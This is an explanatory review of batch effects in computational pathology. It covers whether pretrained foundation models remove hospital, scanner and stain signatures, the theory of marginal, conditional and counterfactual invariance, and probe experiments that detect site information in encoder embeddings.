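# Do pretrained foundation models remove batch effects? Testing learned representations for hospital, scanner and dataset signatures

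## What batch effects are and why pretraining was expected to remove them

A batch effect is a systematic difference between groups of samples that comes from how people collected or processed them rather than from what is being studied. Batch effects occur throughout biomedicine, including in gene-expression measurements, radiology, and pathology, where doctors diagnose disease from thin slices of tissue. A machine learning model trained to recognise a disease may partly learn to recognise the laboratory that processed the samples. Foundation models, which are large models pretrained on broad data and reused for many tasks, raised the hope that this problem would largely disappear, because a model trained on enough tissue from enough places might learn features that do not depend on where a slide was made.

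*Enabling clinical use of foundation models in histopathology* (Henriksen, Skrede and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates batch effects using two slides from each of 2,875 patients in a colorectal cancer trial. A laboratory in the UK cut one section 4 µm thick, stained it and scanned it. The other section was 5 µm thick, and a laboratory in Norway stained it and scanned it on five machines. When the researchers ran the slides through published foundation models and plotted the output so that similar slides lay close together, the slides grouped mainly by origin rather than biology. Models trained on that output to predict survival gave the same patient different scores depending on the laboratory and the scanner. Biology can explain little of this, because both sections came from the same tumour.

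In most datasets, hospitals also differ in the patients they treat. A site signature, the information in an image that reveals which hospital it came from, can therefore include real differences in disease as well as batch effects. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen, 2025) distinguishes biological features, which reflect the patient's true condition, from confounding features, which come from staining, equipment, image processing and noise. In images from real hospitals, the two kinds of feature are mixed together.

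### From tissue to prediction

Technical variation enters at every step between the patient and the computer. The laboratory first preserves the tissue by freezing it or by fixing it in formalin and embedding it in paraffin wax, and each method leaves its own artefacts. A technician then cuts a thin section, usually 2 to 5 µm thick, depending on the diagnostic laboratory. In *Impact of Tissue Thickness on Computational Quantification of Features*, Shah, Polónia and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of this choice. They had one technician cut 16 thyroid specimens at eight thicknesses from 0.5 to 10 µm, then stained all the slides in one batch and scanned them on one scanner. Thicker sections were darker and blurrier. The measured size of cell nuclei increased with thickness up to 4 µm, and their average brightness at 2 µm and at 5 µm differed significantly from that at 3 µm. Two laboratories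 that both follow normal practice can therefore produce different measurements of the same nuclei.

The laboratory then stains the tissue, nearly always with haematoxylin and eosin (H&E), which colours nuclei blue-purple and most of the rest pink. The shade depends on the stain's formulation and on how long the tissue sits in it. *A protocol for evaluating robustness to H&E staining variation*, from August 2026, notes that reagents and workflows vary within a laboratory as well as between laboratories, so one hospital's slides can form several batches. Scanners also differ in calibration, resolution and focus. A scanned whole-slide image often has about ten billion pixels, so software compresses it, commonly as a JPEG, and the compression can also differ by source.

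An image of that size is too large for most models to process at once. *Do Histopathological Foundation Models Eliminate Batch Effects?* (Kömen, Dippel and colleagues, 2024) uses a typical set-up, in which software cuts each slide into several thousand patches of 256 by 256 pixels, each covering about an eighth of a millimetre of tissue across. An encoder, the pretrained part of the system, turns each patch into a list of numbers called an embedding. The nine encoders compared in the paper produce embeddings of between 384 and 2,048 numbers. A small classifier then labels each embedding, for example as "tumour" or "normal". The simplest classifier is a single layer that computes a weighted sum of the numbers for each possible label. To label a whole slide, another small network pools the embeddings of its patches.

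The encoder usually stays frozen, and only the small classifier learns from diagnoses. The classifier's only input is the embedding. If the embedding carries traces of the stain or scanner that correlate with the diagnosis in the training data, ordinary training doesn't prevent the classifier from using them.

### Site signatures before foundation models

Much of the evidence comes from two public collections. The Cancer Genome Atlas (TCGA), which two US government institutes began in 2006, covers 33 cancer types and over 20,000 tumour and matched normal samples, by the National Cancer Institute's count. Its slides come from more than 140 institutions, many of which contributed only certain cancers. CAMELYON is smaller and more uniform. *1399 H&E-stained sentinel lymph node sections of breast cancer patients* (Litjens, Bandi and colleagues, 2018) describes its slides, which were collected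 from five Dutch medical centres to help others build software that detects breast cancer spread to the lymph nodes. The first part, CAMELYON16, has 399 slides from two hospitals, Radboud in Nijmegen and the university hospital in Utrecht. Each hospital used a different make of scanner, so nobody can separate hospital effects from scanner effects in CAMELYON16.

In digital pathology, the problem first became hard to ignore in TCGA. In *The impact of site-specific digital histology signatures on deep learning model accuracy*, Howard, Dolezal and colleagues (2021) trained neural networks to identify the hospital that had submitted a slide, across six cancers and over 3,000 patients. The networks' AUROC ranged from 0.964 to 0.998, depending on the cancer. AUROC is the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance level and 1 is perfect. A network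 given the patients' clinical characteristics instead of the images averaged only 0.623, which suggests that differences between the patients explain only a small part of the signature. Standard methods of evening out stain colour lowered the image networks' scores, but the average stayed above 0.85.

In a second experiment, Howard and colleagues took slides from a single hospital and added an artificial staining artefact to 23 of them. A network identified the altered slides perfectly, and still scored 0.934 after the researchers converted the images to normalised greyscale. Real hospitals' signatures responded to this conversion in much the same way. The researchers concluded that staining was a leading cause of the signatures, though they did not test for compression, which others had found to be a strong confounder in TCGA.

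A network's ability to identify a slide's hospital becomes harmful only when researchers train and test a model on slides from the same hospitals and the condition they want to predict is more common at some of them. Howard and colleagues compared the usual random split of the data with one that put all of a hospital's slides in either the training set or the test set. Of 56 patient and tumour characteristics that models could predict under the random split, 51 became harder to predict under the second, and 20 were no longer detectable. The score for predicting genetic ancestry among breast cancer patients fell from 0.798, which appeared useful, to 0.507, which is worthless.

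The average loss across all characteristics was 0.069, but it varied. Tumour grade and subtype, which pathologists can recognise under the microscope, showed little or no loss, while several mutations with no obvious visible form became undetectable. According to the study, some of the loss may also reflect real differences between the hospitals' patients. Still, the results are strong evidence that published accuracies for TCGA were too high for many tasks.

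These networks were trained end to end on a particular question, but an encoder can pick up the signature without being trained on tissue at all. *Biased data, biased AI* (2023) compared two older networks with the same architecture on 8,579 TCGA slides. Features from the network trained on everyday photographs identified the source institution with 70% accuracy, compared with more than 86% for features from the network trained to distinguish TCGA's cancers. Part of the higher figure may reflect cancer type, since knowing the cancer narrows down the hospital. The 70% figure is harder to explain away, and it shows that general-purpose visual features carry the signature even without training on medical labels.

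### Why pretraining raised hopes

Expert labels are slow and expensive to produce, whereas unlabelled slides are plentiful. Self-supervised pretraining uses these slides to train an encoder on tasks whose answers come from the images themselves, without labels for the disease or the source hospital. *Foundation Models in Medical Imaging* (2025), a review of more than 150 studies, describes the main types. In contrastive learning, the software makes two altered copies of a patch by cropping, flipping or recolouring it, and the encoder learns to give the two copies similar embeddings while keeping them apart from those of other patches. In self-distillation, a "student" network learns to match the output of a "teacher" network on differently altered copies of a patch, without needing other patches for contrast. In masked modelling, the model learns to predict parts of the image that have been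 hidden.

Kömen and colleagues explained in 2024 why one might expect such encoders to be immune to batch effects. The training data come from many sites, so a quirk of one laboratory's stain helps with only a small part of the data, while the shapes of cells and glands recur throughout. An encoder of limited size would therefore seem to do better by learning the shapes. Training on the altered copies has a similar effect, because an encoder that must produce the same embedding after the colours are changed at random is penalised for recording the exact shade of pink. The encoders were also in fact doing better on new data. As recently as September 2026, *Domain-generalizable oral cancer classification* held that encoders pretrained on slides from many centres can be expected to resist stain and scanner variation better than a network pretrained on ordinary photographs.

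*Impact of tissue staining and scanner variation*, a study from February 2026, compared seven models on 14 kinds of soft-tissue tumour. The foundation models consistently beat the conventional networks on slides from both the home institution and elsewhere, but even the best of them lost 6 to 10% of their accuracy on slides that other institutions had stained. Adding a few such slides to the classifier's training data closed much of the gap. This is useful for deployment, but it would hardly have been necessary if the encoder had already discarded the stain.

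### What the training objective rewards

The main reason to doubt that pretraining removes batch effects is the training tasks themselves. Kömen, de Jong and colleagues (2026) write in *Towards robust foundation models for digital pathology* that self-supervised methods are designed to capture any differences in the data, including technical ones. In contrastive learning, for example, the encoder has to match a patch to its altered copy. Suppose a training batch holds N patches, spread evenly over H hospitals. With no information, the encoder has a 1/N chance of finding the match. If it registers only the look of each hospital's slides, it can rule out every patch from the other hospitals, which raises its chance to H/N. The usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the right answer, so it falls from log N to log(N/H). With 1,000 patches from ten hospitals, the loss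 falls from 6.9 to 4.6 before the encoder has learned anything about tissue.

Recolouring the copies weakens this cue only to the extent that the random changes resemble those laboratories actually introduce. Howard and colleagues found that correcting the stain colour had very little effect on differences in image texture between hospitals. Other pretraining tasks have the same problem. To fill in the hidden part of a patch pixel by pixel, a model needs information about how strongly the visible part is stained. Self-distillation has no wrong answers to rule out, but the encoder must still give different images different outputs, and it can use a stable difference in staining to do so.

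*Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) describes a method designed to stop models from relying on hospital cues. All the candidate matches for a patch come from the same combination of scanner and stain, so recognising the scanner cannot help the model find the right one. The paper also casts doubt on the assumption that pretraining data come from many sites. It notes that most leading pathology models were trained on private collections from a single institution or a few health systems. A million slides from one hospital network may contain less technical variety than one would expect from a collection of that size.

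The pretraining objective makes site information useful, but less so if an encoder can solve the task well enough from the tissue alone. The only way to find out how much site information an encoder keeps is to measure it, which requires some care about exactly what we measure.

### Three claims to keep apart

Someone who says that a foundation model "handles" batch effects could mean any of the following:

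1. Its average accuracy across hospitals is higher than that of earlier models.
2. Its embeddings contain no information about the hospital.
3. The predictions made from its embeddings do not depend on the hospital.

An encoder can be more accurate and still retain information about the hospital in its embeddings. In the 2024 comparison by Kömen and colleagues, the newer encoders had better reported performance but generally carried stronger site signatures. The hospital can also influence individual predictions even when average accuracy is good. BIFOLD, the Berlin institute where several of the 2026 study's researchers work, describes a classifier that confidently labelled a plainly malignant patch as normal because the patch came from a hospital the classifier had associated with healthy tissue. A few such errors barely change average accuracy, especially if the test data contain the same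 association.

Predictions can also become more consistent without any change to the embedding. Henriksen and colleagues kept the encoders frozen and changed only how they trained the network on top, adding a penalty when two scans of the same tissue received different scores. Each patient's scores then agreed much more closely across laboratories and scanners. The encoders' output still showed where each slide had come from, but a classifier can give little weight to information it does not need.

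If an embedding contains no information about the hospital, a classifier that uses only the embedding cannot base its predictions on the hospital. But removing all of that information may not be desirable. If one hospital treats more advanced cancers than another, an accurate description of the tumours will contain some information about the hospital, and an encoder could remove it only by describing the tumours less well.

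## What invariance means and when it is possible

Let X be an image, Z the embedding that an encoder computes from it, C the site that supplied the image, and Y the label, such as cancer or normal tissue. Invariance to the site can then mean any of four properties:

- Marginal independence: Z has the same distribution at every hospital. Nobody can use it to guess the hospital better than by chance.
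- Conditional independence: within each label, Z has the same distribution at every hospital. Cancers from hospital A have the same spread of embeddings as cancers from hospital B, and so does normal tissue.
- Counterfactual invariance: Z would be the same for a given piece of tissue if a different hospital had processed it.
- Prediction invariance: the output of the classifier has one of the properties above, whether or not Z has it.

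Counterfactual invariance compares a sample with versions of itself from other sites, whereas marginal and conditional independence compare groups of samples. The definition comes from *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues, 2021), and was motivated by tests that change "tasty Mexican food" to "tasty Indian food" in a review and check that the predicted sentiment does not change. Write X(c) for the image that would have resulted if the site had been c, with all else fixed. A predictor f is counterfactually invariant if f(X(c)) = f(X(c′)) for every pair of sites, except in cases of probability zero. For a tissue sample, "all else fixed" means that the tumour stays the same and only the cutting, staining and scanning change.

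Much of the theory comes from research on fairness, where C is an attribute such as sex or race, but the mathematics is the same when C is a hospital. Fairness researchers call marginal independence of the prediction "demographic parity" and conditional independence "equalized odds".

### Which properties imply which

Whatever holds for Z also holds for any prediction computed from Z alone. The reverse fails, since a classifier can ignore part of Z.

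If the disease is equally common at every hospital, conditional independence implies marginal independence, because each hospital's embeddings are then the same mixture of the same two distributions. Even then, marginal independence does not imply conditional independence. *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues, 2019) shows this with a one-dimensional example. Samples from the first site are spread evenly between −1 and 0, and samples from the second between 1 and 2. The label is 1 above −½ at the first site and below 1½ at the second, so the rule "label 1 between −½ and 1½" classifies every sample correctly. Suppose we add 1 to every value from the first site and subtract 1 from every value from the second. Both sites are now spread evenly between 0 and 1, so they can no longer be distinguished by their values. But label 1 occupies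 the upper half of the range at one site and the lower half at the other. Any classifier that uses only these shifted values is wrong about each value at exactly one site, so its error rates at the two sites add up to 1.

If the disease is more common at one hospital, no useful embedding can satisfy both marginal and conditional independence. Let a share p of the samples at hospital A and a share r at hospital B be cancers. Under conditional independence, cancers have the same density f₁(z) at both hospitals, and so does normal tissue, f₀(z). The overall density is then p·f₁ + (1 − p)·f₀ at A and r·f₁ + (1 − r)·f₀ at B. These differ by (p − r)(f₁ − f₀), which marginal independence requires to be zero everywhere. Since p and r differ, f₁ must equal f₀, so the embedding contains no information about the disease.

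Counterfactual invariance implies one of the two kinds, depending on the causal structure. Veitch and colleagues prove that if the label Y causes the features, a counterfactually invariant prediction is independent of C given Y. If the features cause the label, and an unobserved common cause links the label to C, the prediction is independent of C without conditioning on Y. A tumour changes how tissue looks, so diagnosis from slides mostly falls under the first case, and conditional independence is the property to test for.

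Enforcing the wrong kind of independence can make a model less accurate or more sensitive to the feature it should ignore. Veitch and colleagues planted an artificial marker in common words such as "the" in Amazon clothing reviews and made it correlate with the review score. They penalised their language model for violating either marginal or conditional independence, then switched the marker in the test reviews. With the conditional penalty, which matched the causal structure, as few as 1.4% of predictions flipped. With the marginal penalty, 2.8% flipped at best, and a strong penalty greatly reduced accuracy. In a second task with the same causal structure, the researchers swapped positive and negative adjectives, and the marginal penalty made the model more sensitive to the swap.

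The theorem assumes that, once the label is known, the parts of the image that the site does not affect are statistically independent of the site. This is often untrue of hospitals. Suppose Y records only "cancer" or "normal" and one hospital treats more advanced cancers. An encoder that gave each tumour the same embedding wherever its slide was made would be counterfactually invariant, but the distribution of its cancer embeddings would still differ between the hospitals. Veitch and colleagues acknowledge that in such cases their penalties discard more information than they should.

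Independence also does not imply counterfactual invariance. *Results on Counterfactual Invariance* (Fawkes and Evans, 2023) proves that no set of independences bounds how often a prediction would change with C. In a two-scanner version of the argument, a classifier outputs "cancer" on scanner A and "normal" on scanner B for half of the patients, and does the opposite for the other half. Nothing visible in the data determines which half a patient belongs to. On both scanners, 50% of patients get a "cancer" result, so the output is independent of the scanner, but rescanning any patient on the other scanner would reverse their result.

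In most fields the counterfactual image is hypothetical, but a laboratory can rescan a slide or cut a second section from the same block, and comparing the two embeddings comes close to a direct test. Exact equality is too much to expect. Fawkes and Evans also prove, for variables with discrete values, that in almost all causal models the only counterfactually invariant functions are those whose inputs C does not affect. The scanner affects every pixel of a slide image, so by this standard almost the only perfectly invariant encoder would give every image the same embedding. Useful claims about counterfactual invariance therefore concern how far the embedding moves and whether the movement changes a diagnosis.

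### When hospitals see different amounts of disease

Marginal independence is the wrong goal for removing batch effects whenever disease prevalence differs between hospitals.

Suppose that hospitals A and B supply the same number of samples, and that 80% of A's samples and 20% of B's are cancers. Take an ideal encoder whose embedding contains only the correct diagnosis, with no trace of stain or scanner. Guessing A for every cancer and B for every normal sample will still identify the hospital correctly 80% of the time. Before the diagnosis is known, the two hospitals are equally likely, so the uncertainty about which one a sample came from is 1 bit. Knowing the diagnosis changes the odds to 80 to 20, which reduces the uncertainty to −0.8 log₂ 0.8 − 0.2 log₂ 0.2 ≈ 0.72 bits. The diagnosis therefore carries about 0.28 bits of information about the hospital, which an encoder can remove only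 by getting diagnoses wrong.

Zhao and colleagues put a number on the damage. Their theorem covers any method that computes an embedding and then applies one classifier to it at both sites. Let ε_A and ε_B be the error rates at the two sites, d_Y the distance between the sites' label distributions, and d_Z the distance between their embedding distributions. Provided that d_Y is at least as large as d_Z,

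ε_A + ε_B ≥ ½ (d_Y − d_Z)².

The distance is the square root of the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far two distributions lie from their even mixture, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). For two sites of equal size, the divergence between the label distributions equals the information the label carries about the site. In the example, this divergence is 0.28. A fully invariant embedding has d_Z = 0, so the two error rates must add up to at least 0.139, which means the classifier gets at least about 7% of samples wrong on average across the two sites.

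The bound from Zhao and colleagues understates the unavoidable error. They note that it is not the tightest possible, and in their own example of the two shifted sites it gives 0 although the errors add up to 1. *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations* (Zhao and Gordon, 2019) gives a much tighter bound with a simpler argument. If the prediction is independent of the hospital, the classifier calls the same share q of samples cancer at both hospitals. The error rate at each hospital must be at least the gap between q and the true share of cancers, which is 0.8 at hospital A and 0.2 at hospital B. The two gaps add up to at least 0.6 whatever q is, so at least one hospital has an error rate of 30% or more.

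A classifier can reach 0.6, but only by treating the same kind of tissue differently at the two hospitals, which invariance was supposed to prevent. For example, it could diagnose everyone at A correctly and, at B, call all the cancers and three quarters of the healthy samples cancer. Both hospitals would then have 80% positive results. If the classifier must also treat the two hospitals alike within each label, its output cannot depend on the disease, as shown above. If it calls a share t of all samples cancer, its error rate is 0.8(1 − t) + 0.2t at A and 0.2(1 − t) + 0.8t at B. These always add up to 1, which is no better than a coin toss.

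Zhao and colleagues looked for the effect by training networks to recognize handwritten and photographed digits from three collections with different digit frequencies. They used adversarial training, which trains a second network to identify the collection an embedding came from and trains the encoder to prevent that identification. Accuracy on the new collection rose quickly, in fewer than ten iterations, then slowly declined while accuracy on the original collection kept improving. The decline fits the theory, although overtraining could also produce a similar curve.

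Conditional independence avoids the problem because a perfect diagnosis satisfies it. Among cancers, the output is always "cancer" at both hospitals. *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020) therefore proposes aligning the sites' embeddings within each label rather than overall. Compromises between full accuracy and full invariance are also possible, and *Fundamental Limits and Tradeoffs in Invariant Representation Learning* (2020) works out which combinations any embedding can achieve. In a study of batch effects, a hospital-guessing score above chance does not by itself reveal a technical signature, because the diagnosis alone can help predict the hospital. In the 80/20 example, this raises the baseline from 50% to 80%.

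### A worked example with two coordinates

A hypothetical embedding with two coordinates shows how a strong site signature can be harmless in one study and harmful in another. The biology coordinate b averages +1 for cancer and −1 for normal tissue. The site coordinate s averages +3 for hospital A and −3 for hospital B. Both have random noise with a standard deviation of 1. Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x.

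Checking whether s is positive identifies the hospital from the embedding with probability Φ(3), or 99.9%. It fails only when the noise exceeds three standard deviations in the wrong direction.

If we train a linear classifier to detect cancer on balanced data, in which each hospital supplies equal numbers of cancer and normal samples, the site coordinate s carries no information about the label. With enough data, the classifier's weight on s therefore goes to zero, and it classifies each sample by the sign of b. Its accuracy is Φ(1), or 84%.

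Suppose we next train the classifier on data in which every cancer comes from hospital A and every normal sample from B. The two classes now have means of (1, 3) and (−1, −3). When the noise is equal in all directions, the best linear rule weights each coordinate by its mean, so the classifier uses the sign of b + 3s. On new samples with the same pairing, a cancer's score averages 1 + 9 = 10 with a standard deviation of √(1 + 9) ≈ 3.16, so accuracy is Φ(3.16), or 99.9%. If we reverse the pairing, a cancer from hospital B has an average score of 1 − 9 = −8, with the same standard deviation. Accuracy falls to Φ(−8/3.16) = Φ(−2.53), or about 0.6%, because the sign of the score almost always matches the hospital rather than the class.

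Suppose a better encoder moves the biology means to +2 and −2 and leaves the site coordinate unchanged. Balanced training now gives an accuracy of Φ(2), or 98%. After training on the fully confounded data, the score is 2b + 3s. A cancer from the hospital that had no cancers in the training data has a mean score of 4 − 9 = −5, with a standard deviation of √13 ≈ 3.61, so accuracy on reversed cases is Φ(−1.39), or about 8%. For biology means of ±m, accuracy on reversed cases is Φ((m² − 9)/√(m² + 9)).

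| Biology means | Hospital read from embedding | Cancer accuracy, balanced training | Confounded training, same pairing | Confounded training, pairing reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ±1 | 99.9% | 84% | 99.9% | 0.6% |
| ±2 | 99.9% | 98% | over 99.9% | 8% |
| ±3 | 99.9% | 99.9% | over 99.9% | 50% |
| ±4 | 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 92% |

The site signature is identical in every row, but accuracy on reversed cases ranges from almost zero to 92%. Knowing how accurately the hospital can be identified from an embedding is therefore not enough to predict how badly a classifier will fail. That depends just as much on the strength of the biological signal and on the training data.

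The classifier trained on the balanced data shows that a signature can be present and harmless. Moving a sample's site coordinate from +3 to −3 would not change the predicted diagnosis, so the prediction is counterfactually invariant although the embedding is not. If this classifier were applied at the 80/20 hospitals, with biology means of ±1, it would call 70% of samples cancer at A (0.8 × 0.84 + 0.2 × 0.16) and 30% at B. Its output would correlate with the hospital only because the disease does. The encoder does not guarantee this invariance, because another team using it with less balanced data could get the classifier that fails.

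Most real datasets lie between perfect balance and perfect confounding. In the 80/20 example, the classifier can read the site almost without error, and the prior odds of cancer are 4 to 1 at A and 1 to 4 at B. When the biology coordinate b has means of ±1, it contributes 2b to the log-odds. By Bayes' rule, a classifier that makes the best use of the site should therefore call a sample from B cancer only if b exceeds (log 4)/2 ≈ 0.69. It then detects Φ(1 − 0.69), or 62%, of cancers at B, compared with 84% for a classifier that ignores the site. With means of ±2, the coordinate contributes 4b, the threshold falls to 0.35, and the classifier detects 95% of cancers at B, compared with 98%. When the correlation is only moderate, a stronger biological signal makes up for most of the harm. This may be part of why Kömen and colleagues found newer encoders more stable under moderate confounding despite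 their stronger site signatures.

With biology means of ±1, using the site in this way raises overall accuracy from 84% to 89% as long as the hospitals keep the same disease rates. The gain comes from cases that fit the pattern, while accuracy falls for patients with cancer at hospital B. Jones, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2024) prove a general version of this result in *Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks*. They call a method that removes group information from an embedding "effective" if ordinary training would have retained that information, and "harmless" if nothing useful for the label is lost at test time. No method can be both when the test data have the same distribution as the training data, because ordinary training retains the information when it helps, and it would help just as much on the test set. A benchmark that draws its training and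 test slides from the same hospitals will therefore tend to make invariance look harmful.

Jones and colleagues also carried out 660 training runs on chest X-rays, skin images and retinal images, with patient groups standing in for hospitals. When they split the data at random, adversarial removal of the group information left accuracy unchanged or lowered it in all eleven combinations of dataset and group. They then introduced a bias into the training data and tested on data without it. Removal helped only when the bias came from altering one group's images, the case most like a scanner effect, and the group was easy to recognise from the image. When the bias was in how common the disease was or how people had labelled it, removal brought little or no benefit. Where the group was hard to recognise, removal lowered accuracy considerably, perhaps because the encoder had to discard features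 that also described the disease.

We can read off the weight on "the site coordinate" only in a toy model. In *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in image-based models for disease detection*, Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2021) note that it remains unclear how to tell whether a model uses a patient characteristic that it encodes.

### Why classifiers rely on easily available features

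In the two-coordinate example, the heavy weight on s after confounded training is statistically correct, because the site predicted the label better in those data (99.9% against 84%). But real networks can rely on a feature more than its reliability warrants.

*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes a feature's predictivity, which is how reliably it indicates the label in the training data, from its availability, which is how easily a model can extract it from the input. To vary the two independently, the researchers built datasets much like the toy model, with a "core" feature that matched the label 90% of the time and a "shortcut" feature that matched it no more often. They embedded both features in a 100-dimensional input and made the shortcut more available by multiplying it by a constant. They measured bias as how much more a trained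 model relied on the shortcut than the statistically optimal classifier did.

When the two features were equally predictive, the networks relied mainly on the amplified one. With enough amplification, they relied on it even when it was less predictive than the core feature. The bias grew with the number of layers. Linear models showed little bias, but a single hidden layer of nonlinear units was enough to produce it. The researchers also derived this difference between linear and nonlinear models mathematically for very wide two-layer networks, using approximations.

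Amplification should not matter to an ideal linear classifier. Multiplying the site coordinate in the toy model by ten, noise included, leaves the hospital readable at 99.9%. The classifier can make exactly the same predictions by dividing its weight on that coordinate by ten.

Researchers often place small linear classifiers on top of frozen encoders, but linearity does not reliably prevent shortcut learning. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) show this in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*. They gave a linear classifier one coordinate that always matched the label, another that matched it 90% of the time but was ten times as large, and 298 coordinates of noise. After ordinary training on 1,000 samples, the classifier labelled all of them correctly. Its accuracy was below 40% on test data where the large coordinate matched the label only 10%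 of the time, even though the first coordinate still matched it every time.

The training procedure causes this. When a linear rule can separate the training samples perfectly, gradient descent on the usual loss approaches the rule that clears a fixed margin on every sample with the smallest overall weights. A coordinate that is ten times as large needs only a tenth of the weight for the same effect, so relying on it keeps the weights small. Many small weights on the noise coordinates can then combine to fit the 10% of samples that the shortcut gets wrong. Hermann and colleagues had neither perfectly separable classes nor spare noise coordinates in their main experiments, which probably explains why their linear models did better. A frozen embedding with a thousand coordinates and a few hundred labelled slides looks more like the set-up of Puli and colleagues.

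In images, a feature's availability depends a good deal on how much of the picture it fills. Hermann and colleagues trained a standard image network on pictures of a circle and a square whose colours both indicated the label, and the network relied more on whichever shape was larger. They then trained networks to classify birds against land or water backgrounds. The networks relied on the background more than an optimal classifier would, and they made fewer mistakes on birds in the wrong setting when the researchers enlarged the bird or removed patches or colour from the background.

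A stain colours the whole slide and a scanner's sharpness affects every pixel, while the cells that determine a diagnosis may fill only a small part of a patch. By this account, site signatures should be highly available in pathology. Kömen and colleagues found that many of the directions in which pathology embeddings vary most also separate the hospitals well, so they suggest the same explanation for the errors they observed. *Do Center Biases Propagate?* (Carretero, Meseguer and colleagues, 2026) reports that the effect of site signatures on the diagnosis of a whole slide depends on how strongly hospital and label are correlated in training, on the encoder, and on the network that pools the patches.

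## Guessing the hospital or dataset from the embedding

Researchers can test whether an embedding contains information about the hospital by training a probe to predict each sample's source. A probe is a simple classifier that takes frozen embeddings as input. The test requires no diagnoses or rescanned slides, so it works on almost any collection with known sources.

### How the test works

In 2024 Kömen and colleagues applied the test to nine pathology encoders and two slide collections. One had 210 slides of squamous cell lung cancer from five TCGA contributors, including the Mayo Clinic and the Prince Charles Hospital. The other, CAMELYON16, had lymph node slides from two Dutch hospitals. Each collection covers a single organ and disease, so a probe cannot use tissue type to predict the source.

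The researchers froze each encoder and labelled the embedding of every patch with its source. They drew roughly 50,000 patches per source, so chance accuracy was about 20% for the TCGA set and 50% for CAMELYON16. They used 60% of the patients to train the probe, 10% to choose its best version and 30% to test it. Patches from one slide share a stain, a thickness and a patient, so if the patches had been divided at random instead, the probe could have identified the hospital by matching test patches to slides it had trained on, without learning anything that applies to the hospital's other slides.

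Kömen and colleagues trained three probes on the same embeddings. The nearest-centroid classifier averages the training embeddings from each source and assigns a new patch to the source with the closest average. The nearest-neighbour classifier finds the five training patches with the closest embeddings and picks the most common source among them. The linear probe learns a weight for every coordinate, so it can ignore coordinates that do not help identify the source.

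The nearest-centroid and nearest-neighbour classifiers depend on distance, so they generally succeed only if the hospital shifts the embeddings by a large amount relative to other variation. A linear probe can succeed even when the shift is small. Suppose two coordinates both contain the same tissue measurement, which is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 5, and the first also has 1 added for hospital A and 1 subtracted for hospital B. The hospitals' averages are (1, 0) and (−1, 0), so the nearest-centroid classifier uses the sign of the first coordinate and is right Φ(0.2), or 58%, of the time. A linear probe can subtract the second coordinate from the first, which cancels the tissue measurement and leaves exactly +1 or −1, so it is always right. The samples lie along two parallel lines, one for each hospital, so the nearest-neighbour classifier does well if the training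 samples are dense along those lines, but badly if many other coordinates spread the samples out.

The linear probe matters most in practice because the simplest diagnostic classifier has the same form, so it can learn any site signal that the probe can.

### Hospital signatures in pathology encoders

On CAMELYON16, the linear probe identified the hospital almost perfectly. On the five TCGA sources, its accuracy was over 90% for most encoders. The two distance-based probes scored over 90% on CAMELYON16 and over 75% on TCGA for most encoders, so the signature is usually large. The linear probe stayed far above chance for all the encoders, which ranged from 11 million to 1.1 billion parameters and were pretrained on up to 1.5 million slides. Normalising the stain colours first lowered the scores but did not remove the signature.

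The linear probe cannot rank the encoders because nearly all of them score close to 100%. Simpler probes still found differences, extracting less site information from Virchow, which was trained on 1.5 million slides, than from three other recent encoders (UNI, Prov-GigaPath and Phikon). Kömen and colleagues infer that the site signature is present in all four but less dominant in Virchow.

The hospital may have stood out because each collection contained only one cancer, which left the encoders little biology to separate. The comparison by de Jong and colleagues addresses this by using five cancers from five organs and five TCGA centres. They chose ten slides for each of the 20 combinations of cancer and centre that TCGA could supply, and ten patches from each slide. Always guessing the centre Asterand, which supplied every cancer, is right 25% of the time. A probe cannot improve on that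 by recognising the cancer or organ alone, because within each cancer every available centre supplied the same number of patches.

A linear probe (logistic regression) trained on Phikon-v2 embeddings predicted the centre with 99.3% accuracy and the cancer type, such as breast or liver, with 83%. For UNI, the accuracies were 95.6% and 71%. The centre was thus easier to predict than the cancer type, although some patches may contain too little to identify the organ. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025), a later prostate cancer benchmark, summarises these centre accuracies as 93 to 99% for all but one of the ten encoders.

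The exception was an older encoder, listed in the study as SRA_MoCo_v3, with 69% accuracy for the centre. Its accuracy for the cancer type was 49%, far below the others. Across the ten encoders, the two accuracies tended to rise together. De Jong and colleagues suspect that some of the accuracy on cancer type comes from centre features and would not carry over to new hospitals. Another possible reason is that an encoder that records more detail of any kind records more about both. Either way, a low centre accuracy is not much of an advantage when the embedding is also poor at telling organs apart.

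The largest comparison so far comes from PathoROB, the public benchmark behind the 2026 study by Kömen, de Jong and colleagues. BIFOLD reports that linear probes identified the hospital with 88 to 98% accuracy across 20 encoders. Each figure is an average over three collections, with 20 repetitions on each. The researchers balanced the collections so that the biological class would not reveal the hospital. The finding covers both encoders trained on slides alone and encoders trained on images together with text reports.

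### How the signature is spread through the embedding

A signature confined to one or two obscure coordinates would be easy to delete and might do little harm. To see how the signature is arranged, Kömen and colleagues applied principal component analysis to the TCGA embeddings of four encoders. The method finds the direction in which the embeddings vary most, then the direction of greatest remaining variation at right angles to it, and so on. An embedding of 1,024 numbers has 1,024 of these directions, called components, and the first few usually account for much of the variation.

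The researchers repeated the nearest-neighbour test using only the first few components. For UNI and Phikon, ten components (about 1% of UNI's total) gave almost the same accuracy as the full embedding. CTransPath and Virchow needed 20 to 30.

The match is not very surprising, because a nearest-neighbour classifier relies on distances, and the components with the most variation contribute most to them. Discarding the rest therefore changes few neighbours. The high accuracy in those components is more informative, since they could have reflected cell density or the amount of connective tissue instead, with information about the source only in the smaller components.

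In a second analysis, Kömen and colleagues computed an AUROC for how well each component's value alone separated the sources. Many of the leading components separated them well, as did some further down. Removing a few directions would therefore leave some of the signature in place, and would also remove any biological information those directions carry.

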